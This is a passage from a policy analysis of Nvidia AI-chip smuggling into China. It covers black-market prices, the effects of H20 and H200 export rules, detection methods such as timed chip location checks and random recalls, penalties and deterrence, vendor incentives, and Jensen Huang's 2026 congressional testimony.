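Software matters less here than in a comparison with Huawei's chips, because the H20 and a smuggled B200 both run Nvidia's software. Legal risk varies a lot between buyers. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes the trade inside China as simply a market, where independent repair shops make up for some of the missing service by salvaging parts from dead boards. But Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions. Such a company should be willing to pay extra for a licensed chip, while a start-up with no foreign business has little reason to.

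The formula has to count the work that the buyer wants the chip to do, which matters a lot for the H20. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, before the April 2025 restriction. That is about $82,000 per H100e. Smuggled H100s sold for less, between $48,000 and $52,000 each, in three large deals that journalists uncovered in 2024. But the H20 has slightly faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate answers for users.

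| | Legal H20 | Smuggled H100, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | About $13,000 | About $50,000 |
| Computing power | 0.16 H100e | 1 H100e |
| Price per H100e | $82,000 | $50,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| Price per terabyte a second | $3,300 | $15,000 |

The H100 prices include a share of the server and the H20 price probably doesn't, so the H20 was somewhat more expensive than the table shows. For training, which mostly needs computing power, the smuggled H100 was cheaper even after the smuggler's mark-up. For generating answers, a buyer who could get H20s should have paid no more than about $11,000 for a smuggled H100. Legal H20 sales could therefore draw customers who ran finished models away from smugglers, but developers who wanted to train models had little reason to switch.

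### Smuggling while the H20 was legal

Smuggling seems to have been fairly limited in late 2023, but Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024, the year the H20 went on sale, is about 159,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Sales of the H20 did not end smuggling, although it might have grown faster without them.

The comparison with 2023 offers some support for the theory. Until BIS tightened its rules that October, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which did most arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. For training, the H800 was a much better substitute for the H100 than the H20 was, and there was less smuggling while it was legal. But Nvidia also made far more H100s in 2024 than in 2023, demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, and smugglers needed time to find suppliers and customers. Smuggling could have increased for any of these reasons even if the rules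 had not changed.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't separate these causes. Epoch AI divided its 2024 total between quarters based on Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so the rise during the year comes from an assumption about supply. Nobody has published an independent count by quarter.

### The H20 restriction of April 2025

The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China in the roughly three months after the US government stopped H20 sales. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s in computing power. The sales look like strong evidence that buyers turned to the black market when they lost their legal supply, and Epoch AI believes the restriction increased the incentive to smuggle.

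However, there is no matching figure for the three months before the restriction, so we know that black-market sales were large but not how much they rose. We can't use Epoch AI's model to estimate the rise, because a jump in the largest dealers' sales is one of its assumptions.

The price also fits the theory poorly. If Chinese buyers had been competing for smuggled chips to replace their H20s, we would expect the price to have risen. A billion dollars for 44,000 H100e is about $23,000 per H100e, less than half the price in the 2024 deals. The figure is approximate because Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips, but the difference is large.

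Newer chips probably explain most of it. Nvidia's Blackwell generation reached the black market in the same months, and the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip. A B200 does about 15 times as much computing as an H20, so many B200 buyers would presumably have wanted one even if they could still have bought H20s.

The largest known shipments have the same problem. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China just after the H20 restriction, but the scheme had been growing since 2024, and those involved allegedly switched to Blackwells as soon as they could get them. They may also have been rushing to ship before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May. Quartz reported that Malaysia's imports of advanced GPUs rose by more than 3,400% in early 2025, which suggests that supply on the smuggling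 route was already expanding for other reasons.

Some H20 customers probably bought smuggled chips instead. Chinese companies had been spending around $3.5 billion a quarter on H20s, so even if those customers made all the purchases in the Financial Times' figure, the total would be less than a third of their earlier spending. Undetected sales could raise that share. The rest of the money may have gone to rented chips or to Huawei, or buyers may have relied on the H20s they already had.

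### The H20's return in July 2025

Demand for black-market chips appeared to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again, according to Epoch AI. This is perhaps the best evidence from the H20's history that legal sales reduce smuggling, but it is weak. Epoch AI gives no figure for the fall, which may have begun before many H20s could have reached customers, in which case buyers might have been waiting to find out what they could get legally.

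The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying H20s and restricted imports, so the legal supply never properly returned. If the theory is right, black-market sales should have recovered once buyers realised this. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether they did.

Counts of dealers don't help much either. Quartz wrote in July 2025 that more than 70 distributors were openly marketing restricted chips, which would suggest that the market had survived the H20's return. But The Wall Street Journal had reported the same number a year earlier, and Quartz may have been repeating it.

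By late 2025 a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan on the black market, or $589,000 according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. That was only about 7% above the American list price of $550,000 given by The Next Web (2026), though TechSpot calls it inflated. Chinese buyers could hardly get any new H20s at the time, and Trump did not approve H200 sales until December. Smugglers charged only a small premium despite having almost no legal competition from Nvidia, presumably because they had plenty of servers to sell.

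### H200 approvals and the price rises of 2026

Black-market prices doubled in the roughly six months after President Trump approved H200 sales. Pan and colleagues reported that the price of a B300 server had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by the end of April 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported a price of more than 8 million yuan by June.

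| Period | Goods | Price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100s in large deals | About $50,000 a chip | $50,000 |
| April to July 2025 | Mixed, about half B200s | $1 billion for 24,000 chips | $23,000 |
| Late 2025 | Server with eight B300s | 4 million yuan ($589,000) | $29,000 |
| April 2026 | Server with eight B300s | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $50,000 |
| June 2026 | Server with eight B300s | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $55,000 |

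(The last column counts a B300 as 2.5 H100e, the same as a B200.)

Almost no legally sold H200s had arrived, so prices could not yet show whether legal competition would hold them down. The Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers by July, Quaggin reported, but Nvidia had shipped hardly any chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Chinese regulators limited deliveries to the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, but told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

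The crackdown on smuggling is a simpler explanation for the price rise. The Next Web attributes the rise partly to the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder in March and partly to demand from Chinese AI companies. James also attributes it to Chinese customs freezing shipments of chips that the United States had approved. If that is right, buyers were paying smugglers more partly because they couldn't get the legal chips they had expected, which would support the theory.

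Black-market prices for older and weaker hardware also suggest that weaker chips can replace stronger ones. Servers with A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with enough memory to interest AI start-ups, went from around 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 in June, according to TechSpot. Both prices rose by a larger percentage than the B300's. Buyers who couldn't afford the best chips seem to have bid for worse ones. A general increase in demand could also have raised prices, but it would not by itself explain why they rose more for the weaker hardware.

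Letting anyone in China buy H200s would therefore probably have lowered black-market prices in 2026. Suppose an H200 cost $40,000, including its share of a server and the American fee. A B300 server has about 20 times the computing power of one H200, so by the formula it would be worth at most about $800,000. Smugglers were charging far more than that in June, $1.1 million, though some buyers might pay extra for the B300's lower electricity use. In late 2025 smugglers had charged only $589,000, so H200s at $40,000 would have had little effect on prices then.

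Larger deliveries came in the autumn. At $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 H200s. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 averages 120,000 H100e a quarter, so legal sales were now large enough that they could have reduced smuggling, although it is unclear how many of the chips entered the mainland. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million on 9 November. A rack can hold several servers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that prices had risen since June, but it gives no sign that they had fallen.

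Later price changes will be even harder to interpret. Nvidia announced that it had stopped H200 shipments in the same week that BIS restricted rentals, and both changes should send customers to smugglers. But sellers have also begun offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). If smugglers get hold of those chips, prices could fall while smuggling increases.

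The stop in H200 sales may not last. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). But in August the company had also forecast no such revenue (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), and it then sold $2.4 billion worth.

### Extra chips and extra cover

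Legal sales can increase the number of chips in China even if they reduce smuggling. The H20s imported before April 2025 added about 220,000 H100e. Without those imports, smugglers would have had to bring in another 220,000 H100e for China to reach the same total, on top of the 159,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the whole of 2024. That is hard to believe, given how much it would have cost and how few of the H20's customers needed a chip for training.

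The H200 approvals could have a larger effect. If all ten or so approved companies had the 100,000-chip allowance reported for ByteDance and Tencent, they could buy about a million H200s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Allowing these sales might be reasonable for a government that mainly wants to put smugglers out of business or earn money, but not for one that wants to limit China's computing power.

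The licences also went to companies that were poor targets for reducing smuggling. ByteDance and Tencent were already unlikely to buy smuggled chips directly because of their foreign businesses. They might use smuggled chips that another company holds for them, and licensed H200s would then still replace some of those chips. But a small developer without a licence benefits only if the large companies' legal purchases leave more smuggled chips for others to buy.

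Legal trade can also hide illegal trade. Once a Chinese data centre has thousands of licensed H200s, a visitor can't assume that any other H200s there are contraband. An exporter might also describe H200 servers as H20 servers, since the two chips belong to the same generation and the servers look alike from the outside. BIS's requirement for laboratory tests makes that harder for licensed shipments, but it doesn't affect servers shipped outside the licensing system.

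However, in the large cases so far, smugglers relied on buyers in countries such as Malaysia for cover, so stopping H20 sales to China would not have exposed them. The computing power that weaker chips add to China's total is therefore a stronger objection to selling them than the cover they give smugglers.

Smugglers who lost Chinese customers to legal chips could also sell to other countries. Stan reported that a Shenzhen vendor told the South China Morning Post that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes another Chinese trader offering servers to buyers in Russia. These are only two sellers, but they suggest that satisfying demand in China would not necessarily end the smuggling.

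### What a halt would leave legal

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the main alternative to a smuggled chip would be time on a monitored one. For running existing models, or training new ones below the limits, a smuggled chip would be no more useful than the same amount of monitored computing, and its owner would risk getting caught. Generous access to monitored chips should therefore draw most ordinary customers away from smugglers.

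Legal access to monitored data centres would not draw away buyers who wanted to do a forbidden training run, because no monitored centre could lawfully do the work at any price. The formula therefore gives no upper price limit for these buyers. But a smuggler who could sell only to them would have far fewer customers than dealers in China have now, and inspectors who found a hidden cluster would have fewer innocent explanations to consider.

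The access would have to work in practice. American approval of the H200 did little for Chinese developers while customs officers were holding up the chips, and a right to monitored computing would do as little if inspectors took months to approve each project. Either government could cause such delays, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve mid-sized training runs.

Raising the training limit would probably do less to reduce smuggling than making approvals quick. A developer who wants to match the best existing models might find training under the draft's limit as poor a substitute as the H20 was for a B200. A limit high enough to satisfy that developer would allow the training the halt is supposed to prevent.

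The cutoff for monitoring clusters is a harder choice, because it would create a new class of hardware just below it. The draft's cutoff of 16 H100e is based only on computing speed, so an owner could keep 100 H20s without monitoring, with over seven times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. The H20s would be no faster for training, but they could run large models for many users, so manufacturers would have a good reason to design more chips like them. This could lead to a large legal trade in small sets of chips. Someone who connected 63 sets of 16 H100e with fast links could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. A lower cutoff would make it harder to collect that many chips unnoticed, but it would also give more ordinary owners a reason to hide theirs.

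## How diverted chips are detected and smugglers punished

American investigators can stop a shipment before it reaches China or trace it afterwards. In most known cases, they traced it afterwards. That may put a smuggler in prison, but the chips stay in China, where American officers can't seize them.

### Stopping a shipment or tracing it later

Some smugglers fail before they get any chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the defendants in the alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China through Thailand ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, including 600 with restricted chips. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. In the Janford case, agents stopped ten supercomputers with H100s, though other chips got through.

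Intercepting chips requires someone to suspect a particular order in the short time before it crosses a border. Investigators who trace a shipment later have more evidence, because banks and freight forwarders keep records and one of the smugglers may talk. But David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years. The FBI arrested Earthmade's owner about two years after the last alleged shipment. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a smuggled chip may have done much of its useful work before anyone is charged.

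### Checks on buyers and data centres

BIS can refuse a licence application, but smugglers generally avoid applying by pretending that the sale doesn't need a licence, so the exporter's own checks matter more. Exporters must investigate "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a reseller's actions unless they knew about the diversion. American law also covers foreign resellers. BIS can fine them without another government's help, but prosecutors may need a foreign government to extradite them.

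Customs officers have even less information. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States. BIS and American customs can see the filings, but these contain only what the exporter chose to declare. Once the goods are in Malaysia, the United States depends on Malaysian officials to notice if the goods leave again.

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could put into practice within about a year. These are the most relevant to diverted chips:

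| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Checking who owns the buyer | Medium | Useful before a sale, not for monitoring afterwards |
| Inspecting a data centre by video | Medium | Staff can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Visiting a data centre | High | Takes a lot of staff and money |
| Recalling random chips | High | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
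| Timing replies from chips | High | Fails when a chip is off or offline |

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit. The Supermicro case involved alleged replicas, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials, test whether the machines work and look for tampering on the serial-number labels. Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS's records total past shipments, but most owners don't have to keep an inventory for the agency.

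Recalling random chips would avoid much of the travel. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or consulate. An owner who had sent them to China would struggle to get them back in time. If a third of a company's chips were missing, a random recall of ten would include at least one of the missing chips about 98% of the time. The owner could still put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, so embassy staff would need training to spot this.

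Whistleblowers could expose smuggling schemes whose paperwork looks legitimate. The large cases allegedly involved brokers, warehouse workers and company insiders, any of whom might have reported the scheme for a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. It has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011, from which Grunewald and Fist calculate that the tips led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a similar programme for export violations. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed the bill in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but it has not become law.

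### Budgets and penalties

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026. Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million, which would bring the total to about $235 million if it was added to the 2025 budget. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. That would double the workforce, so BIS apparently had around 540 positions for all American export controls, including those on Russia and Iran. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is out of date.

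Grunewald and Fist estimate that just three smuggling deals reported in the press made a profit of about $140 million, more than twice the US Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China in the year to May 2026, according to Gerut. Two companies account for more than four-fifths of that. Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty for shipping chipmaking equipment worth $126 million, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Both companies are large and have assets in the United States, whereas a shell company may have no money to pay a fine.

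Whether penalties deter a smuggler depends on how likely they are as well as how large. A rough test is:

*expected penalty = chance of having to pay × size of the penalty*

The trader who sold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million made about $53 million before expenses. Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of its goods, which for this trader would be $206 million. Bosch paid only half the value of its sales to Huawei, which for the trader would be about $52 million.

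| Chance of having to pay | Expected cost of a $206 million penalty | Expected cost of a $52 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $3 million |
| 25% | $52 million | $13 million |
| 50% | $103 million | $26 million |

With the larger penalty, the trader would break even if the chance of having to pay it was about 26%, or about 20% if prosecutors also confiscated the profit. The smaller penalty alone would not cancel out the profit even if the trader was certain to pay it.

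Epoch AI's central guess is that about 25% of smuggled chips are detected, which is close to the break-even point. But that includes chips that only journalists have found. Prosecutors still have to identify the smuggler, prove the case and collect the money, and a dealer in China can usually ignore these efforts. The chance that a smuggler actually pays is therefore probably much lower than 25%. Prison is a stronger deterrent for people the United States can arrest, especially middlemen who get only a small share of the profit.

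Deterrence also weakens when black-market prices rise. In late 2025, a B300 server with a list price of $550,000 sold in China for about $589,000, so a 3% chance of a penalty of twice the sale price would have cancelled out the expected profit. By June 2026 the price was about $1.1 million, and the chance would have had to be 25%. If the arrests of 2026 helped push prices up, they also gave the remaining smugglers more reason to take the risk.

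### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could reveal within days, instead of years, that chips were missing. The usual proposal is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message, since no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away.

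The check has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. This shows which chip replied, and the random number rules out an old recording.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. It multiplies the number of milliseconds by 100 to get the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres.

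If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Malaysia over a slow connection. Using more servers helps to narrow down the chip's location, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide.

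Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, by FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two nearby data centres. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it.

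Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have already built a basic version of the software for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timed replies as a continuous first check, video inspections as a periodic second check, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. CSET found timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections, and similarly recommends combining timed replies with a small number of visits.

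A smuggler could try to hide the chip's location from the server with a relay. A computer in Malaysia would receive the server's message, forward it to the chip in China over a fast private line and send back the chip's signed reply. The server can detect the extra distance only if replies sent without a relay take a predictable time. If ordinary internet traffic makes those times vary by 20 milliseconds, the server has to allow for that delay, and a relay of up to 2,000 kilometres could go undetected.

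Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler with physical access to a chip might also extract its secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then answer as if it were the chip. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and in small tests their method recognised up to 100% of the chips.

Rajaraman and colleagues' 5G proposal from November 2026 is mainly meant to make relays harder to hide. They would put a radio inside the chip's package, so that replies wouldn't have to pass through the owner's server and software. A licensed phone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. In their simulations, replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds. A low-latency form of 5G cut this to 2.6 milliseconds, and the server checking the replies then rejected every one relayed from 300 kilometres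 away.

Their chip would also need a "lease" to keep computing, renewed after each successful check. If the radio lost its signal, the lease would expire and the chip would stop until it passed another check. A legitimate chip that occasionally replied late would lose only a little time, but nine late replies in the last 1,000 would mark it as suspicious. Rajaraman and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with one device per cell. It would need new hardware, so it would do nothing about the chips already in China.

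Without leases, a smuggler can defeat a location check by disconnecting the chip from the internet, because it will still work on a private network in China. The method also can't catch a diversion while the goods are in transit, because a boxed chip can't respond to a landmark. A missing response could mean that the chip is in a warehouse, broken or smuggled, so someone has to check in person.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers over 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States. Even if all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that the signed replies reportedly work only on Blackwell and newer chips. According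 to Rajaraman and colleagues, an operator with something to hide can also disable the software, although the lack of data might then attract attention.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections of the data centre, statements by the company ("attestations"), and timed signals from the chip. Inspections would suit data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security.

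Attestations look like the weakest option, since a company that has lied about being the end user can presumably also sign a false statement about where its servers are. The Act's effect would depend on whether BIS accepted attestations alone or also demanded signals or visits.

BIS could not use the Act to require leases like those in the 5G proposal. The Act's text rules out requiring anything that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch", as quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. BIS could learn that a smuggled chip was missing, but the chip would keep working.

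The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff and $12 million up to 2031. That sum is about the black-market price of eleven B300 servers in June 2026. The office expects very few additional people to face penalties.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

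### Detection and punishment under a halt

More money and foreign cooperation would fix several of these problems. Member states could pay for far more inspectors than BIS has, and together they could keep the register that random recalls require. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the United States could build a register that covers re-exports everywhere, because some foreign governments might not help.

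China's participation would probably make the largest difference, because its police could arrest dealers and seize the chips. Investigators who traced a shipment through bank records could then recover the hardware, which American investigators can't do today.

Other weaknesses would remain even if every government cooperated. A disconnected chip would send no signal, and inspectors would have to find undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where nuclear inspectors concentrated on known facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Location checks would also have to be more precise than they are for export controls, because MIRI's draft requires inspectors to know which building a chip is in.

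Better hardware could help, but perhaps not soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter for a chip's operations, are also the least mature. Developing them could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough chips to have them. Ansari argues that tampering need not be impossible, as long as inspectors can detect it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more optimistically that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though this is most plausible for data centres that inspectors already know about.

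A halt would also leave much less time to act, since about 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in under two weeks. Investigators who found the payments a year later could still punish those responsible, but the model would already exist and might have been copied.

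## Why chip vendors do or do not police diversion

Investigators usually trace a smuggled server after it has gone, but the companies that sell it can stop it by refusing the order. Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors can all check their customers. How carefully they check depends partly on what refusing a sale would cost them.

### The vendor's calculation

Suppose an order looks suspicious, but the vendor can't prove that the buyer is lying. Accepting it pays only if this sum is positive:

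*profit on the sale − profit from selling the same chips to someone else − chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty*

If chips are scarce and another customer will pay the same price, the first two terms cancel out, and even a tiny chance of a penalty is a reason to refuse. If nobody else wants the chips, refusing costs the vendor its whole profit. It then pays to refuse only if the chance of a penalty is greater than:

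*profit margin ÷ (penalty ÷ value of the sale)*

The table uses the penalties that Applied Materials and Bosch paid. Applied Materials paid about twice the value of the sales involved, and Bosch paid about half. The margins are illustrative round numbers, but Nvidia keeps far more of each dollar than the companies that build its chips into servers.

| Seller | Assumed margin | Chance needed if the penalty is twice the sale | Chance needed if the penalty is half the sale |
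|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, no other buyer | 70% | 35% | No chance is high enough |
| Server maker, no other buyer | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Either, with another buyer waiting | Any | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

A fine therefore has to be very likely or very large to deter a company with Nvidia's margins, and so far it has been neither. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is a defendant. A penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would equal less than five hours of Nvidia's revenue at its rate in the quarter to 25 October 2026.

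Vendors also have a legal reason not to look closely for diversion, because they generally aren't liable if they don't know about it. A vendor that inspects might learn something that would oblige it to stop selling. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, but prosecutors would have to show that the ignorance was deliberate.

Tighter rules are probably a bigger threat to Nvidia than fines, because they also affect legal sales. A November 2026 rule, for example, added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries. A vendor that fears such rules can try to prevent smuggling or deny that it happens, and denial costs less until the evidence comes out.

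### Whether refused chips had other buyers

If Nvidia had turned down suspicious orders in 2024, it could probably have sold most of those chips to someone else. In May of that year, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that demand for the H200 and the coming Blackwell chips was well ahead of supply. Smugglers wanted the same standard models that American cloud companies were buying.

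The shortage seems to have eased by late 2025, at least for some products. A smuggled B300 server then cost only about 7% more in China than its American list price. If lawful buyers had been struggling to buy servers at the list price, smugglers could presumably have charged more. After the rental rule of November 2026, Asian data centres had to look for new customers and rental prices fell, which suggests that when one buyer is refused chips, another doesn't always take them immediately.

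Even without a shortage, refusing suspicious orders would not have cost Nvidia much. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware over nearly three years, which is about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

The profit on smuggled chips alone therefore does not easily explain weak policing. Nvidia stood to lose more than that profit if the government decided that Southeast Asia was unsafe for exports. But its sales staff may have cared about keeping a large customer, even if losing it would hardly have shown in the company's accounts.

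### Nvidia's account of smuggling since 2025

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and another time dismissed reports of it as "tall tales". Jack Burnham, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, recalls both remarks in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. The remarks were hard to defend even then, because reporters had already verified sellers of restricted chips in China and Singapore had brought its server fraud case.

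Huang gave up this position in early December 2026. On 1 December, two House committees questioned him under oath for about 11 hours. He had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. But he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had agreed that some chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

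Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that his earlier statement was not a lie because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That doesn't answer the accusation, because in 2025 he had denied that there was evidence of any diversion.

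Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that the smuggling happens further down the supply chain. He placed it with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that the end users were not his customers and that identifying them was a real problem. He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers don't send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

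Most known cases fit this explanation, since the lies usually came after Nvidia's first sale. The Supermicro case fits less well because Supermicro buys from Nvidia, and prosecutors allege that its co-founder took part in the scheme. Nvidia can also act despite its distance from the end user. Although it often sells through server makers, it visited Megaspeed's data centres and stopped supplying the company.

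In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. He had also said in his statement to the House that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. The first claim could be true of a vendor that had serious doubts about a customer and kept selling, or of one that had never asked. Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

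Huang also told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes suggest that smuggling has become more politically damaging to Nvidia, but they are too recent to show whether it will refuse more orders.

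### Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang.

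Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's suspicions about Megaspeed began with its own inspections. Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some unopened boxes of servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Unopened boxes are not suspicious in themselves, because servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. After the refusal, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped sales to Megaspeed. Two days before his Senate testimony, according to House Republicans, Huang did not know or recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold there, or what checks it had made.

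Nvidia describes the block as voluntary. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. But Gioino points out that the block came a month after investigators asked for Nvidia's records. Nvidia may have acted because of the boxes, the request or both.

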